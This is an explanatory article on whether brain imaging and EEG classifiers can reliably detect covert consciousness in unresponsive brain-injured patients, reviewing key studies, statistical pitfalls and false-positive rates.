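# Should machine-learning classifiers be trusted to detect covert consciousness in unresponsive patients?

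## How can a brain scan show that an unresponsive patient is aware?

Covert consciousness is awareness in a patient whose behaviour at the bedside does not show it. The question arises when a patient survives a severe brain injury, such as from a road accident, stroke or cardiac arrest, but does nothing that doctors ask. Since 2006 researchers have tested for covert consciousness by giving such patients an instruction, usually to imagine or attempt a movement, and recording their brain activity with functional MRI or EEG. They then use a statistical test to check whether the activity follows the instruction. Some EEG studies do this with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new recordings into classes such as "move" and "rest". A positive result can change how a family and a medical team think about pain relief, rehabilitation and life support.

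### Diagnosis at the bedside

Neurologists distinguish wakefulness from awareness. A patient in a coma has neither, and the eyes stay closed. Most patients open their eyes within about two weeks of the injury. Those who then sleep and wake but show no behavioural sign of awareness are in a vegetative state, which many clinicians now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome because the older name sounds demeaning. These patients may yawn, grimace or cry, and Hawkins notes in *Can she hear me?* (2026) that many specialists attribute this to reflexes. A patient who shows slight or inconsistent but definite signs of awareness is in a minimally conscious state. Specialists add "plus" if the patient follows commands or speaks intelligibly, and "minus" if the patient shows only lesser signs, such as tracking a moving object with the eyes.

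The standard examination for assigning these labels is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, or CRS-R, which Joseph Giacino of Spaulding Rehabilitation Hospital developed in the early 2000s. In *The Covert Consciousness Dilemma* (McDonough, 2026), Giacino describes the procedure as going "up the ladder". The examiner works through 23 items on six subscales, which cover hearing, vision, movement, mouth and speech, communication, and arousal. The items on each subscale range from reflexes to behaviors that require thought. The total score runs from 0 to 23 but does not determine the diagnosis. One clear sign, such as visual pursuit, is enough for a diagnosis of the minimally conscious state, whatever the rest of the score. *The influence of the CRS-R score on functional outcome* explains that two patients with the same total of 7, 8 or 9 can have different diagnoses.

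Without a scale of this kind, doctors often get the diagnosis wrong. Studies from the 1990s found signs of awareness in 37 to 43% of patients diagnosed as vegetative. Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state*, checked whether diagnosis had improved. For 103 patients in Belgian hospitals and rehabilitation centres, they recorded the diagnosis that the clinical team had agreed on from daily observation, then gave each patient the CRS-R. The teams had judged 44 patients vegetative, but the CRS-R found signs of awareness in 18 of them (41%). Staff had most often missed purposeful eye movements. The examiners already knew the team's diagnosis, which may have raised the figure. But the scale counts a response only if the patient repeats it (three correct responses in four trials, for a spoken command), and the result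 is close to the earlier ones.

A better examination would have detected consciousness in those 18 patients. But even a good examination finds no sign of it in patients with covert consciousness, because the injury has damaged the brain pathways that turn intention into movement. In one such patient, researchers traced the problem to a broken connection between the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and the part of the cortex that controls the muscles.

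### What the machines record

In functional MRI, active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, which changes the magnetic signal. The scanner maps this change to within a few millimetres, but the change lags several seconds behind the brain activity. EEG records the brain's electrical rhythms through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks events to within thousandths of a second and can be done at the bedside, but it gives only a rough idea of where they happen. Both methods measure brain activity rather than awareness itself, so the researcher has to argue from the activity to the patient's state of mind.

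It is hard to show awareness with a passive test, in which the patient receives no instruction. Some vegetative patients' brains respond to their own name and not to other names, and people under general anaesthesia show quite complex processing of language. A damaged brain can evidently process speech extensively without the patient being aware of it. An active test is meant to avoid this problem by asking the patient to do something that, on the face of it, only an aware person could do.

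Either kind of test can miss awareness in a patient who has it (a false negative) or find command-following or awareness in a patient who has none (a false positive). Hawkins describes a false negative from an early imagery study, in which a patient showed no response in the scanner but later recovered and reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it. False positives are much harder to catch because no patient can later confirm having been unaware. A patient who remembers nothing may have been aware and forgotten it.

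### Tennis, and a walk through the house

The active test became widely known through a 2006 report in *Science* by Adrian Owen, then at Cambridge, and colleagues. It described a woman who was still in a vegetative state six months after a traffic accident had caused extensive brain injuries. The researchers put her in a functional MRI scanner and told her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds, then to relax, and repeated this cycle several times. In other cycles they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her house.

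The analysis compared the signal during each imagery task with the signal during rest. In healthy people, imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, which lies on the upper surface of the brain near the midline and helps to prepare movements. Imagining the house activates the parahippocampal gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that deals with places, and part of the parietal cortex, towards the back. The woman's scans showed activity in the motor region during the tennis task and in the spatial regions during the house task, and the researchers could not distinguish her activity from that of healthy volunteers.

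Each of the two instructions produced the pattern of brain activity that fitted it, and, as *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* recounts, the activity stopped when she heard "relax". If the sound of a voice had merely roused her brain generally, both instructions should have produced much the same pattern. To do this deliberately, she would have had to understand the instruction, keep it in mind, hold an image for half a minute and then drop it. Shea and Bayne, in *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness*, observe that scientists ordinarily infer consciousness from reports and other voluntary behaviour. Owen's team in effect treated the imagery as voluntary behaviour, and wrote that their results "confirmed beyond any doubt that she was consciously aware".

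### Two objections and a reply

*Science* published two critical comments the following March. In *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, Greenberg (2007) noted that the last word of each command always referred to the thing to be imagined. The woman's brain might have reacted unconsciously to the word "tennis" or "home" without her taking the sentence as an instruction. Greenberg proposed two ways to find out. One was to play her a sentence that mentions tennis but asks for nothing, such as "Sharleen was playing tennis". The other was to tell her to imagine visiting the rooms in her home after playing tennis. The motor region should respond if the last word triggers the activity, whereas the spatial regions should respond if she understands the sentence.

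Nachev and Husain (2007), in their own *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, challenged the inference from brain activity to imagination. Healthy people show a certain pattern of activity when they imagine tennis, but the same pattern proves that a patient is imagining tennis only if nothing else can produce it. The volunteers' scans provided evidence about P(activity | imagining), while the claim about the patient needs P(imagining | activity). The latter depends on how often the same activity appears in people who are imagining nothing, which nobody had measured. Nachev and Husain also criticized the comparison with rest, because "imagine playing tennis" and "relax" differ in their words as well as in what they ask for. They suggested "do not imagine playing tennis" as the control, which keeps the words and reverses the request.

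Nachev and Husain also objected to the phrase "decision to cooperate", which Owen's team had used to describe the patient's response. If the scan had shown nothing, the team would have concluded that she was unaware, without considering that she might have refused. Nachev and Husain argued that an experiment cannot show that the patient chose to comply if no outcome would count as a refusal.

Owen and colleagues replied in *Science* the same year with data from healthy volunteers who heard the key words but had no instruction to imagine anything. The volunteers' motor and spatial regions did not respond as they had during imagery. This is a good answer to Greenberg for healthy brains, in which hearing "tennis" is not enough to produce the response. The duration of the patient's activity also suggests that the word alone did not cause it, since a reaction to a single word should fade well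 before 30 seconds. But Nachev and Husain had already said that the sluggish MRI signal made duration a weak argument. The volunteers' data also could not show how injured brains react to the same words. An injured brain might have lost whatever normally keeps such reactions brief.

The control data are a weaker answer to Nachev and Husain. The volunteers were awake and conscious, so their scans cannot show whether the activity ever occurs in an unconscious person. The data also provide no evidence about whether the activity reflects a choice.

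A later experiment came closer to the test that Nachev and Husain had asked for. In *Brain imaging reveals covert consciousness during behavioral unresponsiveness induced by propofol* (2018), Huang, Vlisides and colleagues gave five healthy volunteers rising doses of the anaesthetic propofol until they stopped squeezing a rubber ball on request. Throughout, the researchers asked them to imagine playing tennis, walking through the house, and squeezing the ball. Once unresponsive, four of the five showed no convincing sign of imagery. The fifth still showed strong activity in the motor planning regions, on time, for both tennis and squeezing, but the response to the house task came about 17 to 24 seconds late.

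Huang and colleagues concluded that the fifth volunteer was conscious and unable to move. A sceptic can take the same scan as proof that the activity survives the loss of consciousness. The volunteer remembered nothing afterwards, but this doesn't settle the question, because propofol blocks memory. Huang and colleagues concede that there is no gold standard for consciousness against which to check the test. The four other volunteers somewhat support Owen's view, since the activity mostly disappeared when they stopped responding, but four people under one drug are weak evidence for a claim about patients with brain damage.

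### From imagery to answers

The next large step was to test more patients and ask them questions. In *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness*, Monti and colleagues (2010) used the two imagery tasks with 54 patients in Cambridge and Liège, some vegetative and some minimally conscious. Five could change their brain activity on command, and four of them had entered the study diagnosed as vegetative. All five had traumatic injuries, and none of the patients whose brains had been damaged by lack of oxygen responded.

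When clinicians examined the five patients again at the bedside, three showed some sign of awareness. This supports the scan results, because an independent method also found awareness. One of the three already had a diagnosis of minimally conscious state, but the other two were among the four diagnosed as vegetative, so a more thorough examination could have corrected their diagnoses without a scanner. In the other two vegetative patients, clinicians found no voluntary behaviour.

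With one patient, the researchers used the two imagery tasks as a code, one for "yes" and the other for "no". They asked questions about the patient's life and read the answers from the scans. Nobody was able to communicate with this patient at the bedside.

Correct answers are much stronger evidence of awareness than imagery on command. A question about a relative's name doesn't contain Greenberg's trigger word, since it mentions neither sport nor houses. To answer, the patient has to understand the question, recall the fact, remember which image stands for which answer, and produce and sustain that image. Researchers can also check the answer against the truth. A patient whose brain activity fell at random into one pattern or the other would be right half the time, so the chance of getting *n* questions right by luck is (1/2)ⁿ, or one in 32 for five questions and about one in a thousand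 for ten. The procedure also partly answers the complaint about choice, because the patient has two responses available and the facts determine which one is right.

In *Cogito Ergo Sum by MRI*, the editorial that accompanied the study, Ropper repeated Nachev and Husain's objection with approval and wrote that the imagery results might be "a shadow on a wall", but found the case for true communication in one of the patients more persuasive. That was one patient out of 54, and the answers are not evidence of awareness in the other four, who passed the imagery test but gave no answers.

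The philosopher Colin Klein has a different worry, which also applies to patients' answers to questions. *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State* (Klein, 2017) compares patients who respond in the scanner with people who have severe akinetic mutism, a condition that destroys the ability to form and maintain intentions. These people hardly ever begin anything on their own, but when prompted they can follow instructions and even reply to questions, as the commentary *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state* explains. A patient might therefore imagine tennis when told to and still lack intentions of their own. Klein accepts that such patients are probably conscious. If he is right, his argument undermines Owen's claim about decisions and intention, but the claim about awareness can still be supported on other grounds.

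### Command-following and experience

In 2015 the neurologist Nicholas Schiff proposed the name cognitive motor dissociation, or CMD, for what these tests detect. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) counted patients as having CMD if they neither followed commands nor spoke intelligibly on the CRS-R but responded to at least one task on functional MRI or EEG. About a quarter of the patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside met this definition. CMD describes a test result and is not the same as covert consciousness. Just over half of the patients with CMD were in the minimally conscious state "minus", so their eye movements or other behaviour had already shown some awareness. The test revealed that these patients could also follow commands.

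Specialists disagree about terminology. *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025) surveyed an international panel of 96 experts, 75 of whom completed both rounds. The panel settled on "covert awareness". Many members disliked "cognitive motor dissociation" (CMD) because it could equally describe unrelated paralysing diseases and because it implies that the patient's cognition is intact, which nobody knows. The panel applies "covert awareness" to patients who may be able to follow commands or communicate by modulating their brain activity, but this term also has a drawback, because it assumes that such responses show awareness, which is disputed.

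At best, an active test establishes command-following, meaning that the patient heard an instruction, understood it and carried it out for long enough to register. Experience has to be inferred from that. This inference is reasonable, since healthy people do not ordinarily carry out sustained tasks on request while unconscious, but it leaves most of what families want to know unanswered. Hawkins reports that they ask whether the patient can hear them, is in pain or is suffering, and a tennis task measures none of these. Ropper insisted that the brain activity gives no evidence of a stream of thought, memory, self-awareness or despair. That seems too strong on memory, since a patient must hold the instruction in mind to follow it. By contrast, Brian Edlow, a neurologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told McDonough that many specialists think anyone who can do these tasks may have quite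 a high level of consciousness.

The most direct evidence about experience comes from people who recover. Michael Young, a colleague of Edlow's, has been interviewing some of them, and one man vividly recalled conversations from a time when people around him did not realise he was conscious. The memories still distress him. But only patients who regain speech and remember can describe what they experienced. Huang's fifth volunteer, who apparently imagined tennis on command, could recall none of it when the researchers asked after the scan.

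## What do the EEG classifiers measure, and what have they found?

The early imagery studies needed an MRI scanner, which many patients cannot reach safely. Rohaut, Eliseyev and Claassen (2019), in *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients*, warn that moving a patient out of intensive care can dislodge tubes and catheters, and that the scan may require sedation, which interferes with the test. EEG can be done at the bedside, and staff can repeat it several times a day, which is especially useful when consciousness fluctuates.

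The EEG response to a command is faint. When a healthy person imagines moving the right hand, rhythms between about 7 and 30 Hz weaken over the left motor cortex. In an injured brain, this change may be small or in an unusual place, and electrical noise from the muscles can hide it. Researchers therefore use a classifier to search many electrodes and frequencies at once.

### Training on one patient's EEG

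For an active test, researchers train a new classifier for each patient. They give the instructions many times and cut the recording into short pieces called trials. They label each trial with the instruction in force at the time, such as "move" or "rest". The labels are certain because the researchers know what they asked for, but nobody knows whether the patient tried to do it.

Software then reduces each trial to a list of numbers called features, usually the strength of the signal in several frequency bands at each electrode. A common type of classifier, the linear support vector machine, gives each feature *x* a weight *w* and adds up a score for the trial:

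*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

The classifier labels a trial "move" if its score is above zero and "rest" if it is below. Training sets the weights and the constant *b* to separate the two kinds of trial by the widest margin.

With thousands of features and perhaps a hundred trials, some set of weights will almost always separate the training trials, even if the EEG is pure noise. Researchers guard against this with cross-validation, in which they set some trials aside, train the classifier on the rest, and then test it on the ones they set aside. They repeat this with different trials until every trial has been used for testing, and count only the test results.

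The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of test trials that the classifier labels correctly. Another is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen "move" trial gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "rest" trial. Suppose three "move" trials score 3, 2 and 0, and three "rest" trials score 1, −1 and −2. The "move" trial has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

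A classifier could reach an AUC of 0.6 by luck. To check, researchers run a permutation test, in which they shuffle the labels, train and test the classifier again, and repeat this hundreds of times. If 20 out of 1,000 shuffled versions do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is 0.02. In most studies, a result counts as positive if the p-value is below 0.05.

A positive result means that the EEG differed systematically between the two instructions. Anything else that changed along with the instructions could also have caused that difference.

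### Three patients out of 16

In 2011 Damian Cruse, Adrian Owen and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that an EEG classifier had detected command-following in 3 of 16 vegetative patients. Each block of trials began with an instruction to imagine moving either the right hand or the toes at every tone. Fifteen tones followed, a few seconds apart, with no repeat of the instruction. Because the tones were the same for both tasks, the classifier could not succeed by picking up the brain's reaction to different words, which had been Greenberg's objection to the tennis study. But the design also grouped trials of the same task together, separated in time from trials of the other task.

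Cruse's team gave its data and software to a group that included Nicholas Schiff and the medical ethicist Joseph Fins. In *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*, Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues (2013) accepted that the classifier was a powerful technique but objected to how Cruse's team had tested its results against chance. Cruse's team had used the binomial distribution, which assumes that trials are independent, like coin tosses. Trials in the same block are not independent if they share muscle tension or a level of arousal.

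For example, suppose a patient ignores every instruction, but their jaw muscles slowly tense and then relax during the session. The blocks run hand, toe, toe, hand. At one electrode, muscle noise averages 2, 6, 7 and 3 units in the four blocks, and the 15 trials within each block hardly differ. A classifier trained on the first two blocks learns that a value above 4 means "toe", and it labels all 30 trials in the last two blocks correctly. Training on the last two blocks and testing on the first two also gives 30 out of 30.

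Under the binomial distribution, the chance of guessing all 60 trials correctly is (1/2)⁶⁰, which is less than one in a billion billion. But the recording contains only one change, a slow rise and fall that happens to match how the researchers paired the four blocks. Four blocks can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so a permutation test that relabels whole blocks gives a p-value of 1/3, which is no evidence of a real effect.

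Goldfine and colleagues ran a block-by-block test of this kind and also changed the cross-validation. The original team had always tested the classifier on a hand block and the toe block next to it in time, whereas the reanalysis used every possible pairing of hand and toe blocks. The following figures, from the technical supplement, *Webappendix for Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*, compare the three positive patients with a healthy volunteer.

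| Person | Accuracy, neighbouring blocks | Accuracy, all pairings | p-value, trial by trial | p-value, block by block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 61% | 56% | 0.0015 | 0.093 |
| Patient 12 | 71% | 59% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.065 |
| Patient 13 | 78% | 80% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.029 |
| Healthy volunteer | 76% | 75% | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.002 |

Only patient 13's p-value stayed below 0.05, and it was not significant after correction for the number of patients. Testing 16 people at a threshold of 0.05 should produce about one positive result by chance.

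Two other checks in the reanalysis supported the objection. The first applied the original method at every moment of the trials, including before the tone. Too many of the patients' results were much better than chance, and too many were much worse. Slow drift can push results in either direction, but following a command should not make a classifier reliably wrong. The second check looked for the usual sign of imagined movement by comparing the EEG before and after the tone, one electrode and frequency at a time. All five healthy volunteers showed a change, including two whom the classifier had missed, but none of the 16 patients did.

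The evidence on patient 13 remains hard to interpret. The classifier could partly distinguish this patient's hand blocks from the toe blocks in the half-second before the tone, when there was no new cue to act on. That looks like drift, but it also happened in one of the healthy volunteers, who may still have been imagining the movement from the previous tone.

The new test was also too insensitive to confirm a response in Patient 13. Four hand blocks and four toe blocks can be relabeled in only 35 distinct ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/35, or 0.029. Patient 13 reached it, but for one patient alone to survive the correction, the p-value would have had to be about 0.003. Eleven of the 16 patients had too few blocks to reach that threshold, however well they performed. Only two of the five volunteers passed the corrected test, although presumably all five did the task. Goldfine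 and colleagues say they did not prove the signals absent. They showed, correctly, that the original analysis gave no good reason to believe the signals were there.

Cruse's group replied in *The Lancet* and pointed to a newer method. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012) had asked a man who had been diagnosed as vegetative for 12 years to try to move his left and right hands, with rest periods in between. Using only four electrodes, they reported EEG evidence that he was attempting the movements. Comparing movement with nearby rest makes slow drift less likely to be mistaken for a response. The method also looks for the usual EEG sign of attempted movement, which Goldfine and colleagues had failed to find in the earlier patients. The result strengthens the general case for EEG testing, but it isn't evidence that the three disputed patients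 were aware.

### Testing in intensive care

Jan Claassen's group at Columbia University tested the method on patients only days after their injury. Through headphones, the patients heard "keep opening and closing your right hand", then "stop opening and closing your right hand", and the same for the left. Inside Precision Medicine's *Covert Brain Activity Predicts Recovery After Acute Brain Injury* describes three blocks, with eight consecutive trials for each hand. According to the review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, a linear support vector machine is then trained to distinguish the EEG after "keep" from the EEG after "stop", using signal strength at different frequencies. If it finds a consistent difference, the patient has CMD.

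Because the two commands alternate, drift over many minutes is much less likely to coincide with them than with Cruse's long blocks. But the wording is again a problem, because "keep" and "stop" sound different and a patient's brain might register the difference without the patient trying to do anything. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Hidden Consciousness Detectable with EEG Just Days after Brain Injury* (2019), Claassen said that some patients may have cognitive processing "sufficient to distinguish commands", which is a more careful claim than saying they can obey them.

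The 2019 study covered 104 patients with bleeding in the brain, trauma or oxygen deprivation. They were not paralysed but did not follow spoken commands. The researchers tested them repeatedly, and 16 (15%) had a positive result on at least one recording, typically within four days of the injury. Half of these 16 could follow commands before they left hospital, compared with 26% of the other patients. A year later, seven of the 16 (44%) could look after themselves for up to eight hours a day, compared with 14% of those with negative results. About a third of each group had died.

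In a larger study, *Cognitive-motor dissociation and time to functional recovery*, Egbebike, Shen and colleagues (2022) screened 598 patients at the same hospital between 2014 and 2021 and included 193. They found CMD in 27 (14%). The main outcome was a score of at least 4 on the eight-point Glasgow Outcome Scale–Extended, which means the patient can be left alone for up to eight hours. Within a year, 41% of the patients with CMD reached that score, compared with 10% of the rest. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Hidden Consciousness Detected with EEG Predicts Recovery of Unresponsive Patients* calls this "a full recovery", which is wrong because a patient with a score of 4 may still need help every day.

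Eleven of the 27 patients with CMD recovered to this level, as did 17 of the 166 without it. Patients who tested positive were considerably more likely to recover, but most of those who recovered had tested negative, so a negative result did not rule out recovery.

Egbebike and colleagues also allowed for other factors that affect recovery. At any given time, patients with CMD were reaching a good recovery at 5.6 times the rate of the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 12.5. The study is too small to support Claassen's statement that CMD is a stronger predictor than any other established factor, since the figure for traumatic injury or bleeding under the skull's inner lining was 4.4, with an overlapping interval from 1.4 to 14.0. The study is also not a fully independent confirmation of the 2019 result, because recruitment covered the same years at the same hospital and many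 of the patients are probably the same.

Still, the recovery figures are the best evidence that the classifier detects something real. If every positive result came from muscle noise or luck, the patients with CMD should have recovered no better than the others. But recovery a year later cannot show that a patient was aware on the day of the test. A patient whose brain still processes two spoken sentences differently may have less brain damage, and so be more likely to recover, whether or not they were consciously listening.

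### Controlling a tone

In October 2026 Claassen's group published a study in *Brain* that gave patients a more demanding task. Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) describes the set-up. The patient hears a beeping tone through headphones, and a recorded voice asks the patient to raise or lower the tone's frequency by trying to open and close the hands. A bedside computer analyses the EEG as it arrives and adjusts the tone accordingly. The voice encourages the patient when the tone changes and congratulates the patient when the tone reaches the target.

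The researchers tried this with 41 unresponsive patients a few days after admission to hospital. After brief training, about one in three could control the tone, including every patient who had shown CMD on a separate test. Lenz (2026), in *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken*, adds that those who controlled the tone later recovered markedly more often.

Controlling a tone is harder to explain as a reaction to the sound of a word, because the patient has to move the tone towards a target and respond to what happens. The agreement with the CMD test is also encouraging, but it is weaker support than a match between EEG and MRI would have been. Both tests use EEG and attempted hand movements, so the same muscle activity could distort both results.

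One in three patients tested positive, about twice the 14 to 15% that the group found in its earlier cohorts. Feedback and practice may bring out an ability that a single round of commands misses. Or the new test may be easier to pass by accident, in which case the extra positive results are weak evidence of consciousness. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know how often the tone reaches its target when nobody is trying to control it.

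No patient has yet used the system to answer a question. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026), Claassen calls it "only a first step". A patient in Monti's MRI study did answer questions, which is stronger evidence of understanding than moving a tone up and down.

### Classifiers that learn from bedside diagnoses

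All of these tests miss patients who are aware but cannot take part. Rohaut and colleagues mention people who can no longer understand language, are delirious or in pain, or cannot hold an instruction in mind for long enough. A group at the Pitié-Salpêtrière Hospital in Paris, including Jacobo Sitt and Lionel Naccache, has developed passive classifiers, which require no effort from the patient.

The EEG features are different because there is no command to respond to. They include the strength of the slow and fast rhythms, the signal's complexity (how hard it is to predict), and the amount of information that distant electrodes share. Some recordings also use a listening test in which short runs of sounds follow a pattern that occasionally changes. The brain can register an odd sound within one run without awareness, but noticing a break in the pattern across many runs seems to require awareness.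 *Large scale screening of neural signatures of consciousness* (Sitt et al., 2014) compared many such measures in 181 recordings. Low-frequency power, complexity and shared information separated the diagnoses best, and a classifier combining them did better than any one alone.

A passive recording contains no "move" and "rest" trials, so researchers train the classifier on recordings from many other patients, each labelled "vegetative" or "minimally conscious". The classifier learns which features go with which label, then assigns a new patient to one of the two groups.

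An EEG classifier might learn the quirks of one hospital's equipment or patients. Engemann and colleagues (2018), in *Robust EEG-based cross-site and cross-protocol classification of states of consciousness*, trained theirs on recordings from Paris and tested it on patients in Liège. The AUC was 0.78, which means that, given one vegetative and one minimally conscious patient from Liège, the classifier would rank them correctly about 78% of the time. That is well above chance and good evidence that the features are not specific to Paris.

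But the labels used to train and score the classifier come from bedside examinations. If it puts a patient with a vegetative diagnosis into the minimally conscious group, that counts as an error, even if the patient is aware and the examination missed it. An AUC of 0.78 implies that the classifier makes many errors, and nothing in the EEG shows which of these were the doctors' mistakes instead. Rohaut and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in such a classifier depends mainly on the quality of its labels, which are known to be imprecise, and they regard command-following as the stronger evidence.

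A classifier can tolerate some wrong labels. Engemann and colleagues switched up to 20% of the diagnoses at random, and performance in Liège held steady. Random mistakes tend to cancel out because the correctly labelled patients outnumber the others. But the mistakes that matter here are systematic, because every patient with covert consciousness and no bedside sign of awareness is labelled "vegetative". If these patients have an EEG pattern of their own, the classifier will learn to treat it as a sign of the vegetative state. It can identify them as conscious only if their EEG resembles that of patients who show awareness at the bedside.

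The group also points to later recovery, which provides information that the original diagnosis did not contain. Sitt and colleagues found that vegetative patients whose EEG was classified as minimally conscious were more likely to regain consciousness afterwards. This suggests that some of the classifier's apparent mistakes reflect something the examination missed. But that may be the capacity to recover, which, as with Claassen's patients, is not the same as awareness at the time of the recording. A more direct check would be to give the same patients an active test and see whether the passive classifier picks out those with CMD, whose labels do not come from the bedside examination alone.

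## How often are the tests wrong?

Researchers normally measure a test's errors by comparing it with a better test, called a reference standard. A biopsy, for example, can show whether a scan was right about a tumour. Covert consciousness has no reference standard. Patients who cannot speak or move cannot confirm that they are aware, and the bedside examination cannot serve as the standard because the brain tests are meant to find what it misses. Schnakers and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they compared the CRS-R with doctors' opinions, and pointed out that an apparent false positive may be a correct result when the standard is weak.

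Most studies use later recovery as an indirect check on the tests. In Egbebike's study, 41% of patients with CMD recovered, against 10% of those without it. This is evidence that the test results were not pure noise, but many could still have been wrong. If a quarter of the positive results were false and those patients recovered at the 10% rate, the others would need a recovery rate of only 51% to bring the total to 41%. Neither a good nor a poor outcome establishes whether a patient was aware when tested. Hawkins reports that 15 to 30% of patients with CMD never regain consciousness, but they may still have been aware on the day of the test.

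Birch (2023), in *Medical AI, Inductive Risk, and the Communication of Uncertainty*, separates doubt about whether the brain responded to the command from doubt about whether a response implies consciousness. No experiment has settled what a response implies. Birch mentions some evidence that sleeping people's brains respond appropriately to spoken commands, although the sleepers later report having been unconscious. Researchers can more easily study whether the brain responded, by testing people known to follow commands and by running the analysis on recordings made without the test's commands.

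### Patients who can follow commands but fail

Bodien and colleagues pooled results from 353 patients at six centres in the United States, Britain and continental Europe. At the bedside, 112 patients followed commands and 241 did not. All 112 should have passed the brain tests, since they had shown they could understand and obey an instruction. Only 43 (38%) did. Even among the 35 who had recovered enough to use everyday objects or answer simple questions, 17 passed.

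The results look different when patients are grouped by which tests they had. A patient who had both tests counts as positive here if either was positive.

| Tests done | Positive, no command-following at the bedside | Positive, command-following at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
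| All patients | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |

One reason for the failures is that the brain tests are more demanding than the bedside examination. A patient can pass at the bedside with a few brief movements, but in the scanner has to keep up a mental task for 15 to 30 seconds, stop when told, and repeat this for several minutes. *An ethical framework to assess covert consciousness* (Young, Koch and Claassen, 2025) calls the current tests insensitive for this reason. Some healthy people fail too. When the six centres tried their methods on small groups of healthy volunteers, between 70 and 100% passed.

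A patient's own account supports this explanation. *Dissociations between behavioural and functional magnetic resonance imaging-based evaluations* (Bardin, Fins and colleagues, 2011) reports three patients who showed no command-following in the scanner. One of them, the woman mentioned earlier, later said she had tried to do the task. Because the test misses more than half of the people who can follow commands, a negative result gives little reason to conclude that a patient cannot.

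### Why 25% is not the prevalence

The study detected covert consciousness in a quarter of its unresponsive patients, and in 20% (28) of the 140 who showed no sign of awareness at the bedside. These rates cannot be generalised to all unresponsive patients, because the centres did not take a representative sample. Many families had heard about the research and approached the centres themselves, as the Harvard Gazette's *Study detects ‘hidden consciousness’ in brain injury patients* explains. Most patients joined months or years after their injury, so those who had died early were missing.

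The rate also varied from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. The centres had different patients, set different tasks and analysed the results differently, and nobody can say how much each difference contributed. When a patient was tested several times with one method, the study used the best result, and Bodien and colleagues could not determine how many poorer results this excluded.

Of the 60 patients who tested positive, 36 had been assessed with both functional MRI and EEG, though they were not necessarily positive on both. A second test makes it more likely that an aware patient will be detected, but also that an unaware patient will test positive by chance. The patients who had both tests may also have differed from the others in ways that made a response more likely.

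Bodien and colleagues found that functional MRI and EEG hardly agreed. Their kappa was 0.02 to 0.04, where 0 means two tests agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. If each test were positive in 30% of patients, by chance both would be positive in 9% and both negative in 49%, so they would agree on 58%. A kappa of 0.02 to 0.04 would raise the agreement to about 59 or 60%.

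Bodien and colleagues suggest that the patients' awareness fluctuated between the tests, or that the two methods measure different things. Both are plausible, since a patient might be alert in the morning but not in the afternoon, or might manage the imagery for one test but not the task for the other. But noise would produce the same pattern, because accidental positives on the two tests would occur in different patients. One way to check for noise would be to repeat the same test on the same patient within an hour. If the EEG results differ over so short a time, that inconsistency would be enough to explain why they disagree with MRI.

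### Positive results without a command

In *Covert Consciousness*, Young, Nagel, Mudrik and colleagues (2025) called for systematic validation of these tests and minimum reporting standards. They proposed a "ghost response check", in which researchers run an analysis on recordings made when the patient had no task, to see how often it comes out positive anyway.

Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, ran this check on ten published EEG analyses, rebuilding each from its published description or public code. They took ordinary hospital EEG recordings from 974 patients and labelled stretches of them "move" and "rest", following each study's timetable. No one had given the patients commands, so any positive result had to be false. They later repeated the analysis on 730 new patients, with the rules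 fixed in advance.

Seven of the ten analyses performed reasonably well, with false-call rates between 0 and 6.9%. Claassen's classifier had the 6.9%, and its rate in the new patients was 3.4%. Both are close to the 5% that its threshold allows. The other three analyses were positive far more often:

- a test that Goldfine's group published in 2011, which compares the strength of the EEG rhythms after a command with their strength at rest
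- the rule that du Bois, Korik and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, used to decide which patients could start training with a brain-computer interface
- a test that Guger's group published in 2018, in which the patient concentrates on vibrations at one place on the body and ignores the others.

| Analysis | First patients | New patients | Coma after cardiac arrest |
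|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfine's group | 23.3% | 22.9% | 11.5% |
| du Bois and colleagues | 22.2% | 24.8% | 27.3% |
| Guger's group | 13.8% | 12.5% | 14.0% |

The last column comes from EEG recorded about 24 hours after the patients' hearts restarted. The du Bois rule was positive in 29 of the 83 patients whose EEG showed almost no brain activity.

Goldfine had objected that Cruse's team treated related trials as independent, and the 2011 test has a similar flaw. It treats several estimates of the EEG's strength after each command as independent, although they come from the same few seconds of brain activity. Gorenshtein and colleagues recalculated the uncertainty by leaving out one whole command at a time. The variance was typically 3.9 times what it would be if the estimates were independent, so the original test's margin of error was about half what it should have been.

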